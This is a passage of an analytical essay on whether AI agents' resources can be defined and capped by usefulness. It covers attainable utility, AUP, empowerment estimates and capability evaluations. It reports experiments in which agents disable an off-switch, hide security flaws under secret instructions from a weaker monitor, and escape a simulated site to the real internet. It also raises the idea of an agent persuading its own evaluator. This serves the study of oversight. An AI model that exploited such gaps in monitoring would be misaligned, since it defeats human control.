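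Usefulness can work in the same way. A login is useful because a server will accept it and the account behind it has certain permissions. These facts about the server and the account hold even if the agent never logs in. Attainable utility works this way too, since it depends on the best policy available to the agent, not the one it follows. This answers the triviality objection better than either of the repairs from management, because it keeps an item's usefulness separate from the agent's success and lets us judge the item before the agent has succeeded.

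The disposition has proved hard to define exactly, because fitness depends on more than how many offspring an organism will probably leave. Suppose one organism has two offspring every year, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but if their descendants do the same, the first line grows fourfold every two years and the second only threefold. A definition based on the probable number of offspring therefore needs a correction for variation from year to year, and then others for other circumstances. The philosopher Robert Brandon's version contains a term that nobody can fill in without examining the particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a formula may amount to a large set of separate measurements instead of a definition.

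Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey later proposed a single formula that avoids many of these problems by considering the long-run growth of every line of descent an organism might have. Like their formula, POWER averages over many possibilities to get one number. Some of the same work also remains, because the formula for POWER is fixed but someone has to specify the goals, the environment and the agent's knowledge for each case.

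### Knowing what an item can do

The circle in knowledge concerns how to identify resources, however they are defined. In *A scientific critique of the resource-base view (RBV) in strategy theory*, Sanchez (2008) lists seven flaws in Barney's theory, including a tautology in how it identifies resources, and argues that the theory gives no adequate basis for picking out the valuable ones. An agent's monitor may have the same problem. Recognizing a login as a resource requires knowing what the agent could do with it, and the cap seems to have been meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

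A definition by usefulness isn't strictly circular, because we can have evidence that something is useful to an agent without watching the agent succeed. The same is true of dispositions such as fragility. A glazier knows that a pane is fragile from its material and thickness, and from what has happened to other panes, without breaking it. Similarly, an engineer can see from a cloud account's permissions that its login opens forty servers.

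Such evidence is easier to get for some things than for others. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues report Richard Makadok's view that a firm can assess the value of a resource when it selects it, but that the value of a capability appears only after the firm uses it. Server time is like a resource in this sense. A new planning method may be more like a capability, because even its designers may not know how much it helps until an agent has tried it.

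Evidence from performance alone isn't enough, as a problem about fitness shows. Suppose biologists estimate from earlier generations that one group of organisms outbreeds another by seven to three, but in the next generation the two groups leave equal numbers of offspring. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the equal numbers were due to chance. Data from still earlier generations don't settle the question, because those numbers may also be due to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists need some way to assess fitness without counting offspring, such as examining how well an organism's traits suit its surroundings.

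Suppose engineers give an agent a login in ten trials and it completes no more tasks than before. The login may be useless, or the agent may have missed a way to use it, or may not have been trying. More trials with the same agent may only repeat the result, while checking the account's permissions could settle the question in a minute.

That remedy depends on somebody knowing where to look. The physical traits that contribute to fitness are too many and too varied for a description of them to replace the definition. Sharp teeth contribute to fitness in one species and thick bark in another. Useful things are at least as varied, and include passwords, fuel, favours and knowledge of a mathematical trick. This variety is why a functional definition is preferable to a list of resources, and also why no general physical test can find resources. People who understand how a particular item works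 have to provide the evidence case by case. If nobody understands an item, the definition may be correct and still give no warning about it.

### A cap on ability by another name

The circle in regulation is more stubborn, and a line of arithmetic shows it. Suppose an agent starts in situation *s* and acquires items *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ. Since marginal usefulness is a difference in POWER, adding it up over all the items cancels everything in the middle:

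MU(*x*₁, *s*) + MU(*x*₂, *s* + *x*₁) + … + MU(*x*ₙ, *s* + *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ₋₁) = POWER(*s* + *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − POWER(*s*).

For example, suppose the agent that makes one choice between two outcomes with independent uniform utilities gets two permissions, each of which adds two more outcomes. The first permission is worth 0.133, as before, and the second 0.057, for a total of 0.190. This total is also the difference between the agent's average utility with six outcomes, 6/7, and with two, 2/3. A rule that the agent may gain at most 0.15 in resources is therefore the same as a rule that its POWER may rise by at most 0.15, and the regulator could have written it without mentioning the permissions.

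A cap on tokens is easy to check, but it relies on the assumption that an agent with few tokens can't do much, and the login in the configuration file shows that this can be false. The functional definition makes the corresponding claim true automatically, because having few resources means being unable to do much more than before. But it also makes resources harder to count, because nobody can add them up without working out what the agent is able to do.

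This objection still stands, but it doesn't make a functional cap incoherent. A speed limit applies directly to speed, and nobody objects to that because cars have speedometers. A cap on ability needs a way to measure ability, and calling the quantity "resources" doesn't provide one.

A narrower definition could be less circular. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues complain that Barney's definition includes everything strategically useful about a firm, including trust and even the competitive advantage itself. They would distinguish between a firm's inputs, the capabilities it uses to select and deploy them, and the act of using them. A cap on an AI agent's resources could similarly count only what the agent acquires from outside, such as money, logins, server time and help from other agents, and exclude its skill in using them.

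If only things that come from outside the agent counted as resources, resources and ability would be different again, and a cap on resources would not just be a cap on ability under another name. But the cap would no longer guarantee a limit on ability, because an agent that works out a new way to use its web browser gains ability without acquiring anything. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as coming from outside, which usefulness alone can't settle. An agent that downloads a manual on network security has acquired a file, but once it has read the manual it may also have a skill that it would keep if someone deleted the file.

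## Does a definition by usefulness catch resources that nobody listed?

A resource list can easily omit a manual that teaches an agent a skill, or anything else whose use nobody has thought of yet. The main reason to prefer a functional definition is that it can cover such things. It would cover all of them if the evaluator knew exactly how the world works and calculated usefulness for every possible goal. Real evaluators have limited knowledge, a model of the world and a chosen set of goals, so their measure will miss any resource whose usefulness depends on something these leave out.

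### Why an unlisted item still raises the measure

Suppose a company lets an agent edit its shared calendar, and the building's software unlocks a meeting room for whoever has booked it. Hardly anyone would list calendar access as a way to open doors. But the agent can now open the door by booking the room, so its attainable utility rises for any goal that needs the room, even if nobody has noticed the connection.

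The same argument works for any item. Let *L* be the set of lotteries the agent can bring about without the item, and suppose the item adds a new lottery, *q*, and takes none away. The agent has finitely many basic policies and can mix them, so *L* already contains every mixture of its own lotteries. It follows from a standard result in geometry that some utility function ranks *q* above everything in *L*. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so the item helps with a whole range of goals. If the goal distribution gives every such range some weight, these goals pull the average up, and no goal pulls it down because the agent can always ignore the item. If *L*⁺ is the larger set and *V*ᵤ is attainable utility for the goal *u*, then

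E[*V*ᵤ(*L*⁺)] > E[*V*ᵤ(*L*)].

This is the version for averages of Tarsney's result that a random agent is more likely to choose the wider of two ranges. The proof doesn't depend on what the item is, so the item could be a ramp, a favour or a physical effect that nobody has discovered.

A measure of usefulness that assumes the best possible policy in the true environment includes effects that nobody could foresee. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can affect the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Since different movements lead to different distant futures, an agent that can lift a finger may already have an enormous range of futures to choose from under this measure, and calendar access might add almost nothing to that range. Naiff and Goel want measures of impact to count only effects that someone could roughly predict. A measure of usefulness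 needs the same restriction, which makes it depend on what somebody knows.

### Things that become resources

Erich Zimmermann, an economist who studied raw materials, set out a functional theory of resources in *World Resources and Industries* (1933, revised in 1951). He used "resource" to mean a function that a thing can perform in achieving some end, not the thing itself. He called anything without such a function "neutral stuff". Political Capitalism's *A Joined Debate*, an online appendix to a book on business and energy, compares this term with Carl Menger's earlier distinction between things and goods.

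Neutral stuff becomes a resource mostly through knowledge. Zimmermann wrote that resources "are not, they become", in a passage reproduced by MasterResource, a blog with a free-market view of energy. Nature sets the outer limits, but people and their culture largely determine how much of nature they can use. Wesley Mitchell, an economist who influenced Zimmermann, wrote in 1941 that no coal or petroleum had existed for the original inhabitants of what is now the United States. That is too strong, since the Hopi burned coal centuries ago, but most of the coal lay underground and was no use to anyone.

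*Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth* (Hill, 1990) extends the theory to "resistances", things that get in the way of what people want. Technology determines which things are resources and which are resistances, and any innovation can move something from one group to the other. For example, early refiners wanted kerosene for lamps and often threw petrol away, until the car gave it a use.

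If Zimmermann is right, a fixed resource list records what people knew how to use when they wrote it. A list from 1850 would probably have included whale oil and left out uranium ore. More care wouldn't have helped much, because the missing knowledge didn't exist yet. Regular revision helps if people revise the list faster than new uses appear, which may be realistic for minerals but is less realistic for an agent that can discover a new use in the middle of a task.

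Zimmermann's own policy views show how hard it is to act on the theory. He thought the profit motive would lead companies to extract oil too fast, and he wanted governments to restrain them. Political Capitalism objects that his theory gave him no way to know that the oil would be worth more later, since people might find a substitute. The appendix argues for free markets, but the objection is fair, because whoever decides what to conserve or cap is forecasting what people or agents will learn to do.

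The theory also distinguishes two versions of the functional definition, one that counts every physically possible policy and one that counts only policies somebody knows. Under the first, coal was a resource before there were people to burn it, while under the second it became one when somebody learned to burn it. Turner and colleagues' two versions of POWER differ in the same way. The argument that a functional definition catches everything relies on the first version. Zimmermann's theory fits the second, which also makes more sense for passwords.

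### What the evaluator's model leaves out

Now suppose that someone evaluates the agent's calendar access with a model of the office in which the calendar is just text that people read. The model contains no doors. Giving the agent access lets it write different text, but doesn't let it into any room. If *M* is the model and item *x* makes no new outcome possible in *M*, then

MU(*x*, *s*) = 0 when calculated in *M*,

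however much *x* would let the agent do in the real office. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it again won't reveal the problem.

A model can also include the door but omit the action that opens it. The evaluator may know that bookings unlock rooms but assume that an agent can book only in its own name. If the software accepts any name, the agent can get into rooms reserved for other people, and the model again gives the wrong answer.

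Naiff and Goel think some error of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody has access to the true rules by which the world changes. They also note that the comparison uses the same model to predict what happens if the agent acts and what happens if it doesn't. A door missing from the model is missing from both predictions, so the difference between them doesn't reveal the error.

Improving the model can also cause problems, because it may change what the evaluator's concepts refer to. Naiff and Goel give the example of a person who loses their religious faith and no longer thinks that private blasphemy has great consequences. Similarly, an evaluator who moves from a model of files to a model of people and institutions may find that earlier scores no longer measure what they were supposed to. If the agent does the calculation itself, as in AUP, it also has a reason to adopt a model in which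 its actions appear to change very little.

A model of the office is also a kind of list, since somebody has to write down the states, the actions and the links between them. It still improves on a resource list because one link can cover many items. Once an engineer adds the link between bookings and doors, the measure gives a higher value to calendar access, the office manager's password and a colleague willing to make bookings on request, without anyone having to list them as resources. But a missing link is harder to spot than a missing line in a list of six budgets.

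Even with an accurate model, a measure of the agent's own ability leaves out the ability of other systems that it sets going.

### Goals that nobody included

The auxiliary goals can be incomplete even if the model is perfect. In the earlier example of AUP, the three goals were obtaining a dataset, booking a flight and checking a quotation. Calendar access helps with none of them, so the agent could take it without any penalty, even though it lets the agent get into the meeting room.

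Choosing goals at random avoids relying on the evaluator's imagination, but it can miss specialised items. If an item helps with a fraction *p* of all goals and the evaluator tests *k* goals drawn at random, the probability that none of the tests shows any benefit is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A random sample of twenty goals has an 82% chance of missing an item that helps with one goal in a hundred, and a sample of three hundred has a 5% chance. Randomly generated goals usually worked in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, but those worlds were so small that most goals involved the same few objects.

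Random goals also can't make up for gaps in the model. A reward function assigns numbers to the states in the model, so if none of those states includes an open door, no randomly drawn goal will require one.

Including every goal over every detail of the world, as the ideal version does, would fix this, but it would also make the useless lamp a resource again. An evaluator can exclude the lamp by leaving out trivial goals, but may also leave out a goal that matters because it seemed trivial.

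Averaging over goals can hide a specialised item's usefulness even when the evaluator has included the right goal. Suppose an item raises attainable utility from 0.05 to 0.95 for one goal in a hundred and does nothing for the rest. With equal weights, its marginal usefulness is 0.009, far below a cap of 0.1. That low value is reasonable for most agents, but an agent with that one goal would get almost all of its attainable utility from the item.

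### Uses that only the agent knows

An evaluator with a good model and a wide range of goals can still underrate an item if they don't know what someone could do with it. Naiff and Goel mention this problem when discussing how large an impact penalty should be, noting that some long-term effects may be "unforeseen by us, but known to the agent".

A cryptographic discovery in November 2026 shows how quickly such a use can appear. RSA is a widely used method of protecting data. A public RSA key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and the protection depends on how much computing it takes to recover the primes. On 6 November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with guidance from human experts, had found two weaknesses in old RSA keys of 1,024 bits. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, explains that someone who wants to break many keys of the same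 length can do one large preparatory calculation for all of them. The agents found a method that then breaks each additional key with about one-thirtieth of the computing that earlier methods of this kind needed.

Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, cautions that this figure comes from a mathematical model and that nobody has yet implemented the method. The researchers didn't attack any real system. Newer keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, also reports.

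Suppose an agent has a copy of an archive of messages protected by thousands of these old keys. The estimated cost of reading the messages fell in November, but the archive itself did not change, so it would have counted the same toward a limit on gigabytes before and after. An evaluator who classified the archive as useless in October would have had good reasons, but would have needed to reconsider a few weeks later.

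The archive's usefulness therefore depends on whose knowledge goes into the measure. The table is based on the assumptions that the new method works as well as estimated and that the agent has enough computing power to use it.

| Who knows the cheaper method | Usefulness over all possible policies | Over policies the agent knows | Over policies the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | high | low | low |
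| Only the agent | high | high | low |
| Both | high | high | high |

The middle row is the dangerous one. The real case shows that AI agents can contribute to finding uses that specialists had missed. It isn't an example of an agent keeping a discovery to itself, because people guided the agents and DeepMind published the results. Counting all possible policies avoids the problem in the middle row, but it has the same flaw as it did with unknown passwords.

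The other weakness involves digital signatures, which let a computer check that something such as a software update comes from the right sender. Many standards add fixed data to a message before a device signs it. Experts knew that this made forgery harder, but not how much it helped against someone who could submit their own messages for signing. In some conditions, it turned out not to help against such a person at all. So permission to submit messages to an old signing device was more useful than it had seemed, and few people would have put it on a resource list.

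Keeping agents away from outdated systems wouldn't be enough to deal with this, because new systems can have weaknesses too. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with the AI model Mythos Preview, found an attack on HAWK, a new signature scheme that was still a candidate for a future standard. The attack halves the scheme's effective key size.

The speed of such work matters to anyone who plans to keep a list or a model up to date. DeepMind's agents also repeated an earlier attack on a test key, in a simulation. According to Antipov, the original experiment took five months and the agents needed less than four days. They used 3.5 times less computing, mostly because of better code and organisation. Computing time is on almost everybody's list, but an hour of it became 3.5 times as useful for this task.

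### When conversation turns into money

Persuasion is a less technical example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The company had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, the charity used in the experiment. Participants chatted by text with either the model or a canvasser, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group talked about something unrelated.

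People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to the AI model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the canvassers' effect. At these rates, a thousand conversations would bring in an extra £66 with canvassers and £213 with the model.

Under a contract like Ye and Tan's, an agent that did this would use some of its token budget and none of its budget for external costs. The contract has no entry for money that other people decide to give. A functional measure would include the gain if its model contained people who can change their minds and have money to spend. If the model treated messages only as text, the measure would leave out the gain.

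The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can raise money by talking to people, but only in small amounts. The participants were giving away a bonus from the study, and the money went to a well-known charity, not to the AI system or its owner. About four and a half months later, the researchers asked the participants to make a new decision about donating and detected no effect of either kind of conversation.

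Persuasion was already a known resource, since Hobbes counted eloquence as a form of power in 1651. The experiment changed the estimate of how much a conversation with an AI system can achieve. Computing time in the RSA case was also a known resource, and the estimate of what it could do changed too. A list can name the right resources and still have limits that are too high, because they were set when each unit could do less.

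In one respect the persuasion results favour an ordinary list. In a separate experiment on political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A limit on words per minute would therefore have removed the AI's advantage over the debaters without mentioning persuasion, but the AI would still have been able to persuade people about as well as a champion debater.

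An agent might also persuade its evaluator. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the worry that an AI system with bad aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it. An evaluator's model of an office may include the staff, the doors and the servers but leave out the evaluator. If the agent could talk the evaluator into approving a request, everything the evaluator can approve is already partly within the agent's reach.

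### A key and an address

A key and an address may be useful only together, like the password and the phone code in an earlier example. Suppose an agent can bring about two outcomes, and could bring about two more if it got into a particular storage unit, either by collecting what is there or by leaving something. It needs both the key and the address to get in, so with only one of them it can still bring about just two outcomes.

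If utilities are independent and uniform, the earlier formula *k*/(*k* + 1) gives these averages:

| What the agent has | Outcomes it can reach | Average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 2 | 0.667 |
| The key | 2 | 0.667 |
| The address | 2 | 0.667 |
| Both items | 4 | 0.800 |

An evaluator who tests the key and the address separately, starting from what the agent has now, finds a gain of 0 for each. The gain from both together is 0.133. Approving both based on the separate tests would therefore be a mistake, even though each test was accurate.

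Testing combinations solves this for two items, but as with the Banzhaf value, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Testing only pairs may not be enough, as the old RSA keys illustrate. According to Antipov, the preparatory calculation takes about as much work as breaking a single key, so the method has no advantage for breaking one key but does for breaking a large collection. An evaluator who considered the keys one or two at a time would therefore see little reason for concern.

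A measure that looks further ahead does better. If the agent has a 10% chance of coming across the address later, the key is already worth 10% of 0.133, or about 0.013. This is an advantage over a list, which gives the key the same status whether the address is secret or public. But the evaluator needs to know that the address exists, that it goes with the key, and how likely the agent is to find it.

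Once the agent has the key, the address adds the full 0.133, so a rule that forbids any single gain above 0.1 would stop the agent from getting it. But suppose the agent read the address in an email last month and nobody recorded it. The evaluator would think the agent has neither item, calculate that the key adds almost nothing, and approve it. To calculate the key's value correctly, the evaluator would need a complete list of what the agent already has, including everything it has read.

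## Can usefulness be measured in a working system?

Even with a complete list of what the agent has, a good model of the world and a sensible set of goals, the evaluator needs a number for how well the agent could pursue each goal. Researchers have estimated such numbers since 2019, first in tiny artificial worlds and more recently for language models that use websites.

### Learning attainable utility in a grid world

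Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five grid worlds. The agent can move one square in any of four directions or do nothing, and in most of the worlds it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square within 20 steps. Each world also has a way to do damage that doesn't affect the reward, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling the agent's own off-switch. The researchers subtracted 2 from the agent's score for this damage, but the agent never observed the deduction.

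The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The agent learned its attainable utility for these goals by trial and error over 6,000 practice episodes, and moved at random for the first 4,000. It could keep a separate estimate for every state, action and goal because each world had only dozens of states.

Five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, as they would if a badly placed crate blocked the way to many squares at once. A few goals might then stand in for many, which is encouraging for measurement but doesn't help with an item that serves only one goal in a hundred.

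The results depended more on other settings. In the crate world the agent did best with a discount factor γ of about 0.996, and did worse as γ approached 1, because long-run values take more practice to learn. The penalty weight λ also had a sharp limit at 1. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, which makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. The agent gains 0.33 by finishing at the default λ of 0.67, but when λ is above 1 the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

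The basic version of AUP failed in the world with the off-switch, where its penalty badly understated a change in the agent's ability. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives the agent 1 for every step it stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the switch determines whether the agent gets about 250 or almost nothing.

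To test their design choices, the researchers also built agents that had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead, then changed one choice at a time. One variant compared each action with the starting state, another compared it with a history in which the agent had never acted, and a third penalised only losses. Under the never-acted comparison, an agent might rescue a vase from disposal, collect its reward and then throw the vase away to return to the baseline. Turner and colleagues report that versions of AUP compared favourably with relative reachability. These tests concern what to compare the agent's ability with. They give little evidence of how accurately anyone can estimate that ability, because the planning versions of AUP all reused the values that the trial-and-error agent had learned.

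### One goal in a much larger world

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent can't keep a table of values for all of them. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which didn't affect its reward.

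The experiment used a single auxiliary goal, which nobody chose for its meaning. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. Another network then learned, over a million steps, roughly how much of this reward the agent could get from each situation.

The table compares the resulting agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

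| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% as many | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% as many | about the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% as many | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

These are good results for a goal unrelated to green cells. Penalizing any difference from the starting arrangement, a cruder approach, prevented more side effects in the second and third tasks, where little changes by itself. In the fourth task, it usually left the agent with no reward.

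The experiment doesn't show that the network estimated attainable utility accurately. Nobody could calculate the true values in a world this large, so the researchers used the learned values instead. There are signs that these were sometimes poor estimates. More complex auxiliary goals tended to produce more side effects, presumably because their values were harder to learn. Using four or eight goals didn't improve results the way adding goals had in the grid worlds, which raises doubts about a definition based on averaging over many goals.

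AUP can tolerate some of these errors. If every estimated change is half the true one, the designers can double λ and get the same behaviour. They don't need to know about the error, because they can adjust λ until the agent behaves well, although Turner and colleagues found that the agent stopped moving when they set λ too high. A cap on the estimated gain tolerates this error less well, because a cap of 0.1 would permit a real gain of 0.2.

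### Replacing attainable utility with scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limits of AUP. The method requires computing optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

Their alternative keeps the form of the penalty but accepts scores from any source, such as a smaller language model's rating of a proposed action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a cautious default. The system then chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, and adjusts λ after seeing what happened:

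new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The designers choose α, the rate of harm they will tolerate, and η, the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase from one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harm is at most about one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove this for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the default is harmless and a high enough λ always makes the system choose it.

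A test of the method used 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model scored each solution using ten calls, each given only the proposed change and four random files from the project.

| How the system chose | Solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
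|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Adjustable λ, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Adjustable λ, target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Adjustable λ, target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets but solved considerably fewer problems. In a text-based adventure game, performance fell less. With a target of 15%, the agent's rate of avoidable ethical violations was 12.7% instead of 21.5%, and it earned about the same reward.

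Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ, on a grid of 120 squares where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The grid was small enough for them to compute the auxiliary values. Both methods did harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjustable version earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. In one winter run of 70 steps, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the adjustable agent visited 36.

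This method looks promising for supervising an agent, but it doesn't measure usefulness, because a weaker model's opinion of an action isn't an estimate of what the agent could attain afterwards. The method also needs somebody to observe the loss. If the loss were a login that put the agent over its cap, observing it would require the measurement that the scores replaced. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true losses are often sparse or uncertain in practice, and that a method for controlling a long-run rate isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

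### Estimating a language model's empowerment

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated a version of empowerment, an agent's influence on what it later observes, for agents that read and write text. Instead of taking a maximum over every way of choosing actions, their version, *effective empowerment*, covers only the policy π that the agent actually follows:

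𝔈(π) = average over *s* of *I*(*a*; *s*′ | *s*),

where *s* is a state the agent visits, *a* is its next action and *s*′ is a later state.

The researchers record many runs and extract triples of what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw some steps later. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same position get nearly the same list. Neural networks then learn to pick out the true later observation from among false ones, both with and without the action given as input. If including the action makes this much easier, the agent's actions had a lot of influence.

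The researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly in small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut an agent's score in a grid world from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its rewards also fell.

The more realistic tests used simulated websites and four language models. On three of the four kinds of site, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. Pooling all the sites reduced it to 0.39. In a separate test of agents using customer-service tools, the pooled correlation was 0.71. Simpler measures of the variety in an agent's behaviour did worse in both tests.

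Empowerment did not always track reward. On a shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. In some customer-service tasks that nearly every model failed, the smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one model had high empowerment but did badly at its tasks. In 40% of its runs it had left the simulation for the real internet. Song and colleagues count this as a failure to predict success, but anyone trying to cap the agent's resources would want to know that it had left.

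In their most relevant experiment, the researchers turned off automatic login on a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a hidden page. One agent, GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the approximation was off by about a tenth of a bit. Even so, the method identified the login as important, although nobody had specified that logins matter. This experiment is the best evidence so far that a functional measure can find an unlisted resource in a realistic setting.

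It found the login by analysing runs in which an agent had already used it. GPT-4o without memory never logged in, and neither did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Their runs alone would have contained no sign that the password opened anything.

Effective empowerment also depends on how much an agent's actions vary. If an agent always does the same thing in the same state, its action gives no information beyond the state, and its score is zero however capable it is. Song and colleagues varied the actions by giving the agents many different tasks. The tasks are not an input to the estimator, but a different set would have produced different runs and perhaps a different score, so the choice of goals can still affect the result.

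### A trial gives only a lower bound

In their small games, Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum empowerment that any choice of actions could produce. The agents fell further below this maximum as the games became more complex, so an agent's behavior can be a poor guide to what it could do.

The same gap affects attainable utility, written here as *V*(*s*). For any policy π that somebody has tried from state *s*,

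EU(π, *s*) ≤ *V*(*s*).

Each trial gives a lower bound on attainable utility, apart from chance errors, and trying more policies can only raise that bound. Keeping an agent under a cap *c* requires an upper bound, *V*(*s*) ≤ *c*, that holds even for policies nobody has tried.

Testing can show that an agent's attainable utility is over a cap, but not that it is under one, because the agent may be capable of a better policy than the one tested. Suppose an agent's attainable utility for obtaining a dataset is capped at 0.8, and the agent gets the dataset in 12 of 20 trials. An engineer then rewrites its instructions, and the same agent succeeds in 19 of 20. The first result was accurate, but only for the worse policy the agent was using.

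A cap on the gain from an item is harder still to apply, because marginal usefulness is the difference between two maximums, and a lower bound on each puts no bound on the difference. The measured gain can be too large:

| | Best policy found in tests | Best policy available |
|---|---|---|
| Without the login | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| With the login | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gain | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Here the testers missed a good way to get the dataset without the login, so they overestimated what the login adds. If they had missed the best way to use the login, they would have underestimated what it adds. Because testers can overestimate the gain, even a large measured gain doesn't prove that an item has put the agent over its limit. Proving that requires an upper bound on what the agent could do without the item.

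Usefulness has a known upper bound in special cases. In a small enough world, a computer can work out the best policy. An engineer can also reason from physical limits, such as the fact that a computer with no connections can't send a payment. Or the engineer can assume the worst, for example that an agent with a cloud login will use every server behind it perfectly. This gives a true upper bound if the model of the account is right, but it may be so high that a cap based on it would forbid nearly every login.

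### When the tests run out

AI companies face this problem when they test models for dangerous abilities, because they justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its abilities don't exceed some level. The best-known general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It roughly measures average ability over many goals, with a set of software tasks as the goal distribution.

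METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks in its tests and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The upper part of that curve is hard to locate if the model rarely fails. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

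Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk, so the company surveyed 16 of its researchers on whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a member of METR's staff, uses this example to argue that outsiders may reasonably distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Capabilities have also been hard to forecast. In January 2026 Cotra's median prediction was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March that already seemed much too conservative.

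METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the results in November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months.

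The new report also covers work that a computer can't easily check, and Newsroom America describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that current models have weaker judgement than one would expect from their coding. But the results are also lower bounds, and people must grade the work, which makes it slow to try many policies.

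Building harder tests is expensive. The METR employee's post estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the tasks took six months to build and agents' time horizons kept doubling every four months, those horizons would nearly triple before the tasks were ready. The post predicts that, at the current rate of progress, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

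### A trend is easier to measure than a level

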